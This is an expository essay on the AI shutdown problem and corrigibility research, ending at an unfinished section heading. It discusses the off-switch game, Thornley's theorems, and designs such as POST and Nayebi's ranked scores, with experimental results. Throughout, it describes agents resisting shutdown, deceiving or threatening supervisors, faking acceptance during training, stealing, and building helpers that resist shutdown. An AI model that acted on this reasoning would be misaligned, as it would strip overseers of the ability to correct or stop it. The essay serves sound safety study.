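Suppose an agent wants to reorganise a company's files. It thinks there is a 90% chance that this will help, with a value of +10, and a 10% chance that it will do harm, with a value of −20. Acting at once is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = 7. Letting a human review the plan first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human will block the action if it is harmful. The off switch is therefore worth 2 to the agent, even though the agent is fairly sure it is right.

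Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, a helpful action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. The limit depends heavily on what the agent believes.

| What the agent believes | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Waiting is best if the human errs less than |
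|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 99.9% chance of +10, 0.1% chance of −20 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% of the time |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −1,000 | −0.1 | 9.9 | 50% of the time |

A more confident agent tolerates less human error. But the last row shows that if an agent sees even a 1% chance of a disaster, it should defer to someone whose judgement is barely better than a coin toss. The danger comes from a confident agent that has not considered the disaster.

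An agent that is certain how much its action is worth to a human gains nothing from asking that person whether to go ahead, and will defer only to someone who never errs. Sometimes people want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a car that was wrongly certain that its route was right would also ignore an adult passenger's objections.

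The result also depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about U. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the action was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing about U from a shutdown and would have no reason to leave the switch enabled.

When they allow for human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when little is at stake and that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues consider both assumptions typically unrealistic. They work out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and find that its choice depends on five statistics.

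An agent with no idea what people want cannot work out which actions are worth proposing, so designers should not simply make their agents as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. An agent that can read its users' emails and documents has many such sources. The more it learns about what its users want, the less it gains from asking them, so it may become harder to stop the longer it works for them.

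### Neth's objections

Russell regards the off-switch game as a step towards provably beneficial AI. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the proof relies on implausibly strong assumptions.

The robot waits because it expects to learn something, and a theorem published by I. J. Good in 1967 shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average. But the theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet either condition. Designers may want agents that give extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact revision also takes too much computation in complicated cases. And an agent that knows it is a physical machine should allow for some chance that its reasoning will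 malfunction. However small that chance is, there is some situation in which the agent does better by refusing free information.

This part of the case shows that exceptions exist, but not that they are common. Neth's other objection, about misleading signals, seems more serious because such signals are an everyday problem.

Suppose an AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. An error rate above that is plausible, because Rob may mishear Alice and people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

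Rob still has no objection to hearing what Alice thinks, because he is worse off only if he has to obey her. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, promising to follow her answer is worth about 39.7 to Rob. Hearing her answer and staying free to ignore it is worth 40, the same as not asking, because he would book the hotel whatever she said.

A defender of the game could reply that if people often get things wrong, a good agent should sometimes overrule them. Neth accepts this for an agent whose starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was appealing because engineers find it very hard to specify what people want, and an agent that always deferred would spare them from getting it right. If the agent defers only when its starting beliefs about people's wishes are sensible, engineers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows a scenario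 from Russell in which an agent is quite sure people will approve of its plan to stop climate change, so it goes ahead without asking and turns the sky permanently orange.

Neth also argues that even if agents nearly always deferred to people, a single failure could be irreversible, and that nobody has shown failures would be rare. The game gives engineers a reason to build agents that are uncertain about what people want, but it cannot guarantee that those agents will let people stop them.

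### Agents that defer alone but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the original game, which has one robot, to cases where each agent must also consider what another agent might do. In the paper's example, two countries use AI systems to watch for cyber threats, and both systems detect a dangerous weakness in the world's undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for its government's approval or shut down. The table shows the payoffs for each pair of choices, with the first system's payoff listed first.

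| | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First system acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First system waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First system shuts down** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off or waiting, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. If the first expects the second to act, it gets 2 by waiting and 2.5 by acting, so it acts. Both waiting and both acting are stable, since neither system gains by changing its choice alone, but each gets half as much when both act. If each system is sure that the other will either act or wait, it should act once it thinks the chance that the other will act is more than two-thirds. This resembles the flash war argument.

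Deference can also break down among agents that, unlike the two countries, have a common interest. Agrawal and colleagues assume in their main model that every agent and the human receive the same payoff. If the effects of the agents' actions add up, any number of agents that would each defer alone will also defer together. But a small departure from additivity is enough to break this result. In one of their examples, an agent on its own defers as long as it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose it expects 0.4, and there is a bonus of 0.15 if another agent acts too. Once it believes the other agent will act, it expects its own action to be worth 0.55 and no longer waits for approval.

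These models are very simple. Apart from the additive case, they cover two agents that each make one decision simultaneously, without communicating. Communication might help in the cable example, since both systems do best if both wait. But it could also help agents coordinate to act without permission, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The models do establish that testing each agent separately is not enough to show that a group of them will defer.

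### Thornley's theorems

The robot's goal in the off-switch game is to do what is best for people, but Thornley's theorems cover agents with almost any goals. They concern the shutdown problem, which is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. When Thornley writes that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, he means only that it acts as if it does.

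The first theorem applies when the agent can influence whether someone presses the button. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a press if the agent leaves the button alone. The agent can reduce this to 10% by trying to prevent the press or raise it to 80% by trying to cause it. According to the theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome without the press will try to prevent it, and one that prefers the outcome with the press will try to cause it.

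This may sound obvious, but the useful part is the list of six conditions under which Thornley can prove it:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
- The agent thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next in each case.
- The agent does not care whether it has tried to tamper with the button, only about everything else that happens.
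- The agent does not mind if probability moves between outcomes that it rates equally.
- If the agent rates A at least as highly as B, and B at least as highly as C, it rates A at least as highly as C.
- If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of that outcome.

The proof follows fairly directly from these assumptions. Since the agent does not care about tampering in itself, its three options differ only in the chance that the off switch is pressed. It therefore chooses the option most likely to bring about the outcome it prefers. For an agent that would rather stay on, that is the option with a 10% chance of a press.

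The theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference about the button, so an engineer might hope to build one. Thornley's second theorem shows why this is difficult if the agent can compare any two prospects, a condition called completeness. He imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to discovering fewer. It can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run, which ends when someone presses the button, or a long run. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to a short run with three. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

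The third theorem concerns patient agents, which will accept less now to get more later. Such an agent may tamper with its shutdown button even if doing so takes a lot of time. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. It would then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, if that let it find the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to control the button. Patience also makes agents useful, because most worthwhile projects take time to produce results.

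Because these are proofs, an agent can escape their conclusions only by violating one of their conditions. Thornley examines the conditions and finds none that engineers could clearly break while keeping the agent both useful and easy to shut down. Researchers have since tried to build agents with incomplete preferences.

The theorems do not show that real agents meet the conditions. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's AI models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. The first theorem also predicts what an agent will do if it prefers to stay on, but does not show that it will have that preference.

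### Thorstad's objections

The most detailed criticism of these arguments is *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), published in June 2026 by the philosopher David Thorstad. He disputes the use of the theorems in the debate over whether AI threatens human existence, but not the theorems themselves. In that debate, sceptics say that people could shut down a dangerous AI, and their opponents reply that this would be hard. Thorstad argues that to support this reply, agents would have to resist a request to stop even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, and not only when stopping would interrupt routine work such as paperwork.

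An agent may have many goals, and some of them may conflict with staying on. For example, an agent that files reports may also care about its users' wishes. Staying on would help it file reports, but disabling its off switch would go against those wishes. Predicting what it will do requires knowing all its goals and how much weight it gives each. A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals that survival is supposed to serve, such as filing reports for a company that the catastrophe destroys.

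Thorstad's next objection is that preferences can depend on what someone has asked for. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it. But if he tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather drop it, and does. In Thornley's first theorem, nobody has asked the agent to shut down, so Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human can make the request.

The request could change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, especially if the human can show how worried they are. An agent that gives weight to a rare disaster may then prefer to be off, even if it doesn't care about tampering as such. Second, tampering would now mean defying someone. An agent that respects people's wishes would care about that, so it would break Thornley's third condition.

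Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). The rewards an agent receives in training are consistent with many goals, which may favour different actions in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these goals. A goal that favours shutting down in the new situation can be turned into another that fits the training equally well, by swapping the value it gives to being off with the value it gives to a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the new goal favours staying on. With nine such states, at most about one goal in ten would favour shutdown.

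Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. For example, a person who finds an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but these options hardly reduce the chance that a decent person will walk away. He also argues that trained AI models learn general lessons, so a model that would not steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in new situations.

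Thorstad adds that experiments on current models do not supply the missing evidence, and that some proposed remedies make agents much less useful. He concludes that the arguments need further premises, especially that agents will be badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them, even when people state those wishes emphatically. He does not claim to have disproved these premises.

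### Replies to Thorstad

The dog example leaves out what happens before the owner gives a command. A dog that always drops things on command may still learn to eat them out of sight. Likewise, an agent that would stop when asked could still prefer not to be asked, and might hide its mistakes or tell its supervisor that all is well. Thorstad would presumably answer that an agent that respects people's wishes would not deceive them either, but that answer depends on how well training can instil this respect.

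In 2024, Thornley gave two reasons to doubt that training can reliably stop an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. First, an agent trained not to block access to the button could still prevent the press in many other ways, such as misleading the supervisor, making threats, building a decoy button or getting another agent to interfere. Developers could train against each of these methods and still not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to tampering or only to avoid those particular methods. Second, the aversion might hold throughout training but be too weak to stop the agent when it finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

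A similar reply applies to the snake example. Models do learn general lessons, but Thorstad concedes that they apply them imperfectly in unfamiliar situations. Developers can train an agent on thousands of ordinary shutdown requests, but they can only simulate the catastrophes that concern him.

Thorstad's point about evidence also depends on what the agent already believes, because a request to stop is a warning only to an agent that thinks the human may know something it doesn't. Neth's confident assistant would take the request as a probable mistake.

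Thorstad thinks an agent that sometimes disappoints people is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning not to. He writes that his dog is often disobedient too, but "he will not eat me". The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and can easily outwit them. An agent could also cause a catastrophe without being hostile, if it believed that its plan was safe and that the people objecting had misunderstood it.

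These replies show that the premises Thorstad asks for are plausible enough to investigate. But he is right that nobody has established them, and none of the replies proves that agents will resist in a catastrophe.

People who design off switches have less reason to wait until we know whether AI agents will threaten humanity. Thorstad doubts that even critics of the view he opposes would deny that, without substantial intervention, some future AI systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. Knight Capital's software caused large losses without resisting shutdown, so an agent's resistance could be expensive even if it didn't threaten humanity. To hold an AI agent to the standard that test ranges set for flight termination equipment, engineers would need good evidence that the agent will not resist, not just a lack of proof that it will.

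## Designs for AI agents that accept being switched off

Researchers have proposed several ways to build agents that do not resist being stopped. Each removes some of the reasons to resist, but none solves the problem completely.

### What such an agent has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have reasons to resist one. Thorstad restates their requirements in four points. A corrigible agent should

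- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates a second set of criteria from the same paper. Most of them reappear in Thornley's shutdown problem: the agent must shut down when the button is pressed, must neither prevent nor cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goal. The ban on causing a press matters because an agent that preferred to be off could misbehave until its owner switched it off. The remaining criterion is that any agents the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands.

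The requirements on these lists go well beyond leaving the off switch alone. If the tractor's radio receiver fails, the farmer has to notice and fix it, whereas a corrigible agent would report the fault or fix it, even though the repair makes the agent easier to stop.

### Making a stop worth as much as continuing

The oldest design comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the person first. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent by adding a correction, so that being stopped is worth exactly as much to it as continuing.

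Suppose an agent values continuing at 100 and being stopped at 5, and the chance of a stop is p. Without a correction it expects

100 × (1 − p) + 5 × p = 100 − 95p

If p is 30%, the agent expects 71.5, so it would give up as much as 28.5 to disable the button. A correction of 95 raises the value of being stopped to 100, and the agent then expects 100 whatever p is. Giving up 1 to block the button would leave it with 99, so it does not block it.

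The correction has to change whenever the value of continuing changes. If the work goes well and continuing becomes worth 120, a stop with the old correction is still worth 100, so the agent again has a reason to resist being stopped. If the value of continuing falls to 80, the agent has a reason to get itself stopped.

Even a perfect correction fails the requirement about repairs. Fixing a broken button at a cost of 1 would also leave the agent with 99, so the agent doesn't fix it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that such an agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will ever shut it down. Suppose a project costs 10 today and pays 50 next year, with a 95% chance that the owner will stop the agent before then. The project returns 2.5 on average, but the agent plans as though it will receive the full 50.

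Thornley also points out that the proposal specifies what the agent should value but gives no method for making it value that. This matters more now than it did in 2010, because developers train today's models on examples and rewards, and there is no line of code where an engineer could enter the 95.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually learns which ones lead to rewards. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) point out in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that if an operator keeps interrupting the agent during training just before it receives a reward, it may learn to avoid the interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button.

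Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose the tractor can reach a field by a track beside the road, which earns a reward of 10, or by a detour, which earns 8. On half of its trips along the track, the supervisor makes it turn back, and it earns nothing. An algorithm called Sarsa values a step by what the agent actually does next, including what the supervisor makes it do. It therefore values the track at 5 and learns to take the detour. Taking the detour is harmless, but by the same calculation the tractor would do better to cut the wire to the receiver, which would make the track worth 10 again.

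Another algorithm, Q-learning, values a step by the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it. It therefore keeps valuing the track at 10 despite the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also show that even an idealised learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments.

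The Q-learning result depends on whether the algorithm treats the interruption as an action or as an event in the world. In the example, the algorithm treats turning back as a poor action by the tractor, so it disregards it. If it instead treats a shutdown as an event after which rewards stop, it will count the lost rewards like any other loss.

The result also does not help with an agent that already understands what a shutdown is. An agent built on a language model can read in an email that its owner plans to switch it off at five o'clock, and work out what that would mean for its task. It could plan around its first interruption without needing to learn from earlier ones.

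*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at once. It criticises newspapers for calling the original work "Google's big red button", arguing that installing a kill switch is technically easy and that the hard part is training an agent not to avoid it. This is a fair criticism for a simulated agent on one computer, but the failures at Knight Capital and Facebook suggest that making a switch that works can also be hard.

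### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's own proposal drops an assumption of his theorems on resistance, which is that an agent can compare any two prospects. People often can't. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

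Thornley proposes designing agents to satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and their results, up to shutdown. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another if both end after the same number of steps, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley uses "prefers" to mean that the agent always chooses one option over the other, and "has no preference" to mean that it chooses between them at random.

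Thornley argues that agents in the real world never choose between two definite running times, because whatever they do, there is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. An agent can therefore compare its options separately for each possible running time. It does not have to choose at random between resisting and accepting shutdown, which would make it useless.

| Option | Value if stopped early | Value if stopped late | Chance of an early stop | Average value |
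|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 4 | 10 | 90% | 4.6 |
| Resist shutdown | 3 | 9 | 10% | 8.4 |

Resisting lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but makes a late shutdown much more likely, so an agent that maximises its average payoff will resist. A POST agent compares only outcomes of the same length. It allows the shutdown because it then gets 4 rather than 3 if it stops early, and 10 rather than 9 if it stops late. Its choice doesn't depend on how likely each length is, provided that both remain possible.

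Thornley proves that this holds generally under two assumptions. The agent must extend POST from definite trajectories to gambles, and it must not give anything up to shift the odds among outcomes between which it has no preference. He illustrates the second assumption with an ice cream shop where a wheel decides the flavour. A customer who doesn't mind which flavour comes up will not bribe the seller to bias the wheel. The agent is then "neutral", meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. If resisting shutdown always means giving up at least a little, and the agent never picks an option when it prefers another, it never resists.

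The assumption that resisting shutdown uses up resources is usually reasonable, since time and computing power used to resist cannot go towards the task. But the theorem also implies that a neutral agent would not use resources to repair a broken shutdown button, because the repair would also change its chance of being stopped. Thornley aims only for agents that allow shutdown, which is less than Soares and colleagues asked for.

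Neutral agents can still plan ahead. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, such an agent will add up an option's value for each possible shutdown time and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is worth $1 whether the agent stops early or late, for a total of $2. The second is worth nothing if it stops early and $3 if it stops late, for a total of $3, so the agent chooses the second. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die, but who would still save for next year.

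### Where neutrality goes wrong

Someone with that belief might also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can work, which earns $1, or steal, which earns $2. If it works, it has a 99% chance of continuing to run and earning another $100. If it steals, that chance falls to 1%. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether the agent stops early or late, so a neutral agent steals.

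Thornley replies that the agent will at least let its owners shut it down, and that they can then train it to dislike stealing. This works for a theft of $2 that somebody notices, but it is less reassuring if the agent's first reckless act does great damage, because the prospect of being shut down doesn't deter this agent as it might another.

Soares and colleagues described a stranger problem, which they called managing the news. Suppose an agent will earn $2 in its first two steps, and then a coin will be tossed. If it lands heads, the agent will run for a third step but earn nothing more. If it lands tails, the agent could earn another $3 in the third step, but there is an 80% chance that someone will stop it first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails, cutting the chance of being stopped to 20%.

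If the agent stops early, it earns $2 with or without the robot. If it stops late, it earns an average of $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes more of the late stops follow a lucky toss. The agent therefore builds the robot, and if it gives both lengths equal weight, it will pay up to about 42 cents to do so, nearly a fifth of the $2.30 it expects to earn without the robot.

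Once the coin has landed, the agent would not give up anything to resist being switched off, so the only danger comes from commitments it makes beforehand and cannot undo. Thornley thinks these will usually take a lot of resources and be easy to spot. But an agent that can write and schedule software might need very few resources to set up a simple commitment, and its owners would need to look for it.

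An agent can also block a shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. As with a missile, the remedy is to have several separate ways to stop the agent, so that no single event can disable them all.

### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train for POST. Their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. Each agent played the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and earned less for repeating a trajectory length it had already chosen often. In round i the reward was

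λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collected, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The number of available lengths is k, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one in all of its first four rounds. In the fifth round, another perfect short run earns 0.9² = 0.81, while a perfect long run earns 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths, but an agent without one does best by picking a length at random and then collecting as many coins as that length allows. Thornley and colleagues prove that any strategy that maximises this reward does both, and their simple agents learned to do so.

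In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with neural networks and tested them on 200 grids not seen in training. The researchers measured neutrality on a scale where choosing evenly between two lengths scores 1 and always choosing the same one scores 0. Ordinary agents scored 0, and those trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. The new agents also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for the length they had chosen, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

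Cullen and colleagues then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the grids. In a separate test, a model could raise its expected score by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. A model with ordinary training did so in 91% of cases, compared with 47% for the model trained to be neutral.

A later version of the study, posted online as *Towards shutdownable agents*, used two larger models and 500 questions structured like the choice in the table above. In every question, influencing the shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length.

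| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Questions where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, then 30% | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, then 23% | 53%, then 0% |

This is encouraging because the models were trained only on choices between definite lengths and had to generalize to gambles. But 23% and 30% are still very high for a safety mechanism. A system that always gave the model's most likely answer would almost never interfere, but many systems sample answers in proportion to their probability, and these would interfere about a quarter of the time.

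One control test suggests that Llama learned a different rule from the intended one. In that test, influencing the shutdown improved the score at every length, so a neutral agent should have done it. Llama still tended not to, as if it had learned to avoid options that affect shutdown. This error is on the safe side, but it shows that a model can pass the main test without acquiring the preference its trainers intended.

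All of these are small models answering multiple-choice questions. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that use computers, which would need many steps to resist a shutdown and would have no labelled options to choose from.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's design gives the agent five separate scores instead of one. In descending order of importance, they reward

1. deferring to the human
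2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding side effects that close off future options
5. doing the task

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience.

Suppose the weights are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The agent scores +1 for deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it, so acting alone loses 2 × 34 = 68 points. Truthfulness, with a weight of 22, also runs from −1 to +1, so it can make a difference of at most 44 points. Side effects can make a difference of at most 21, and the task 2 if its value runs from −1 to +1. Acting alone can therefore gain at most 67 points from these three, which is less than the 68 it loses, so the agent waits.

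Nayebi argues for separate scores by proving that no single reward can meet all the criteria of Soares and colleagues in every environment where the agent can shut itself off, tamper with its own reward, and earn reward from outcomes that people consider catastrophic.

His main theorem covers one round of a version of the off-switch game in which neither the human nor the agent sees everything. If the scores are exactly right and the agent chooses perfectly, it always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary side effects. It then does the task as well as it can within those limits. Unlike in the original game, this holds even if the human makes mistakes, because the agent defers for the sake of deferring, not to learn what the human knows.

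Real training is never exact, so another theorem allows for errors. It limits the chance of a failure to

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where each Δ is a safety margin between the weights. With margins of 10 points and errors of 0.1 point each, the limit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. To guarantee the 99.9% reliability that test ranges require of flight termination equipment, the combined error would have to be below about 0.003 points. Nobody knows how to measure the errors of a large model that precisely, least of all in situations it has never met.

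Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The limit on the chance of failure again depends on the errors. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker rewrites the agent. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever break the rules. The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish running. An inspector could still efficiently check a modified agent over a fixed number of steps. In practice, it would be simpler to delete the modified agent and restore a clean copy.

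An agent that satisfies all the criteria can still do harm if the human approves harmful actions. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human halts the agent whenever the evidence suggests its action would be worse than stopping. The Patriot crews did not manage this in 2003, and they had far fewer decisions to make than the supervisor of a busy AI agent would. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each needs ten seconds of someone's attention, reviewing them takes almost three hours.

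### Teaching a model to value oversight

AI developers take a less formal approach, in which they write down how a model should behave and train it towards that description. In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. A model may object to a shutdown but should not use deception or sabotage to prevent it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from making shutdown evasion a goal of their own.

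Written principles can cover more than a theorem about a shutdown button can, including honesty and the handling of unclear instructions. But under Anthropic's document, the model is meant to weigh its priorities together rather than apply a strict ranking, so it could conclude that an exception is justified. Nayebi similarly criticizes standard training methods for combining every aim into a single learned score, which doesn't guarantee that a model will put obedience before the task when the two conflict.

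The larger uncertainty is whether training produces the behaviour that the documents describe. Thornley warns that trainers may reward the wrong behaviour because they cannot always tell when an agent is interfering with its shutdown. A model that understands its situation might also pretend to accept shutdown during training to avoid being changed, and the training would then appear to have worked.

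He recommends training for good values and for an aversion to resisting shutdown anyway, with POST as a further line of defence. He argues that POST is simple and easy to reward correctly, because trainers can see how long each run lasted but have to judge whether an agent has manipulated someone. Cullen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether POST is easier to instil than good values. If it is just as hard, it will tend to fail in the same cases as the other defences and add little protection.

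### The safety tax

Thorstad thinks some of these designs reduce performance too much. He calls the performance lost to a safety measure a "safety tax", and his main example is POST.

In one of the written grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or delay the shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent delays and gets 4, while a neutral agent delays half the time and gets 3 on average. If the later coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral one averages 51. Both agents get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. The gain of 11% to 18% that they report therefore doesn't account for the reward that the neutral agent loses by not always delaying.

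Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they end up in jail. This ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver can pay $10 to protect a parked car. The driver will wish they had kept the money whether or not someone smashes the windscreen, but they should still pay, because paying makes the damage much less likely. Thornley points out that the driver would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a smashed one. His agent has no such preference between a short run and a long one, so he denies that it is making the same mistake. Even if the agent is consistent, its user may still lose the 49 points.

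It is unclear how much users would lose in practice. The agent chooses randomly mainly in training, where it is certain how long each option would let it run before shutdown. In real use, where this is uncertain, a neutral agent chooses predictably and will make long-term investments. It will also protect itself from accidents, because Thornley counts only a shutdown command as a shutdown. In his example, a robot that collects rubbish can cross a busy road at once or wait. If it crosses at once, it has a 50% chance of doing four units of work and a 50% chance of being wrecked. If it waits, it will certainly do three units. It waits, because crossing at once would yield only two units on average.

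The loss in performance occurs mostly on tasks where an agent should behave well in order to be allowed to continue, as in the choice between working and stealing. Nayebi's agent instead loses time waiting for approval. Either loss could be acceptable for an agent that runs a power grid but unjustified for one that sorts holiday photographs.

### Agents that create other agents

An agent that accepts its own shutdown may still leave behind systems it created that do not obey shutdown commands. According to Nayebi, neither utility indifference nor safe interruptibility rules this out.

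Thornley argues that the risk is limited for POST agents because the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and its copies will be neutral too. To make a capable helper that was not neutral, it would have to retrain one, which is difficult and more noticeable. But a comment in the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST does not rule the risk out, because a POST agent will create helpers if doing so looks worthwhile at every trajectory length.

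Retraining may not be necessary either. An agent with a payment card could hire another company's model that nobody had trained to be neutral, or write an ordinary program that restarts its work every hour. According to the comment, a neutral agent would not spend extra resources to hide such helpers, so its owners would have a good chance of finding them. The owners would still have to look for the helpers and stop each one separately.

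### Obedience to the wrong person

All of these designs give more control over the agent to whoever holds the switch, even if that is a thief, a corrupt employee or a government that wants to silence a service. Authentication blocks forged commands, but not commands from someone who has the real key.

The danger is greater with full corrigibility than with shutdown alone. Someone who can only stop an agent can deprive people of its work, which could be serious in a hospital, but someone who can also alter the agent can turn it to new purposes, and a corrigible agent would help. Soares and colleagues define corrigibility in terms of what the agent's creators regard as a correction, so their definition offers no protection against creators with bad intentions.

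An agent designed to refuse illegitimate shutdown orders can also refuse a legitimate one, either by mistake or because it has reasoned itself into doubt. Anthropic's constitution proposes a compromise in which the model should stop helping if it has been stolen or if the company itself is engaged in extreme misconduct, but should still not resist shutdown or retraining. The switch therefore works for anyone who controls it, and the design relies on people and institutions to keep it from those who would misuse it.

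## Tests of whether today's AI agents stop when told

Nobody can prove how today's AI agents will respond to a stop request, so researchers have to test them. In 63,000 tests published in October 2026, seven models kept working after an authorised request to stop in about 1% to 4% of cases, depending on the kind of work. Earlier experiments found much higher rates, mostly where the instructions were unclear.

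### A shutdown in the middle of a task

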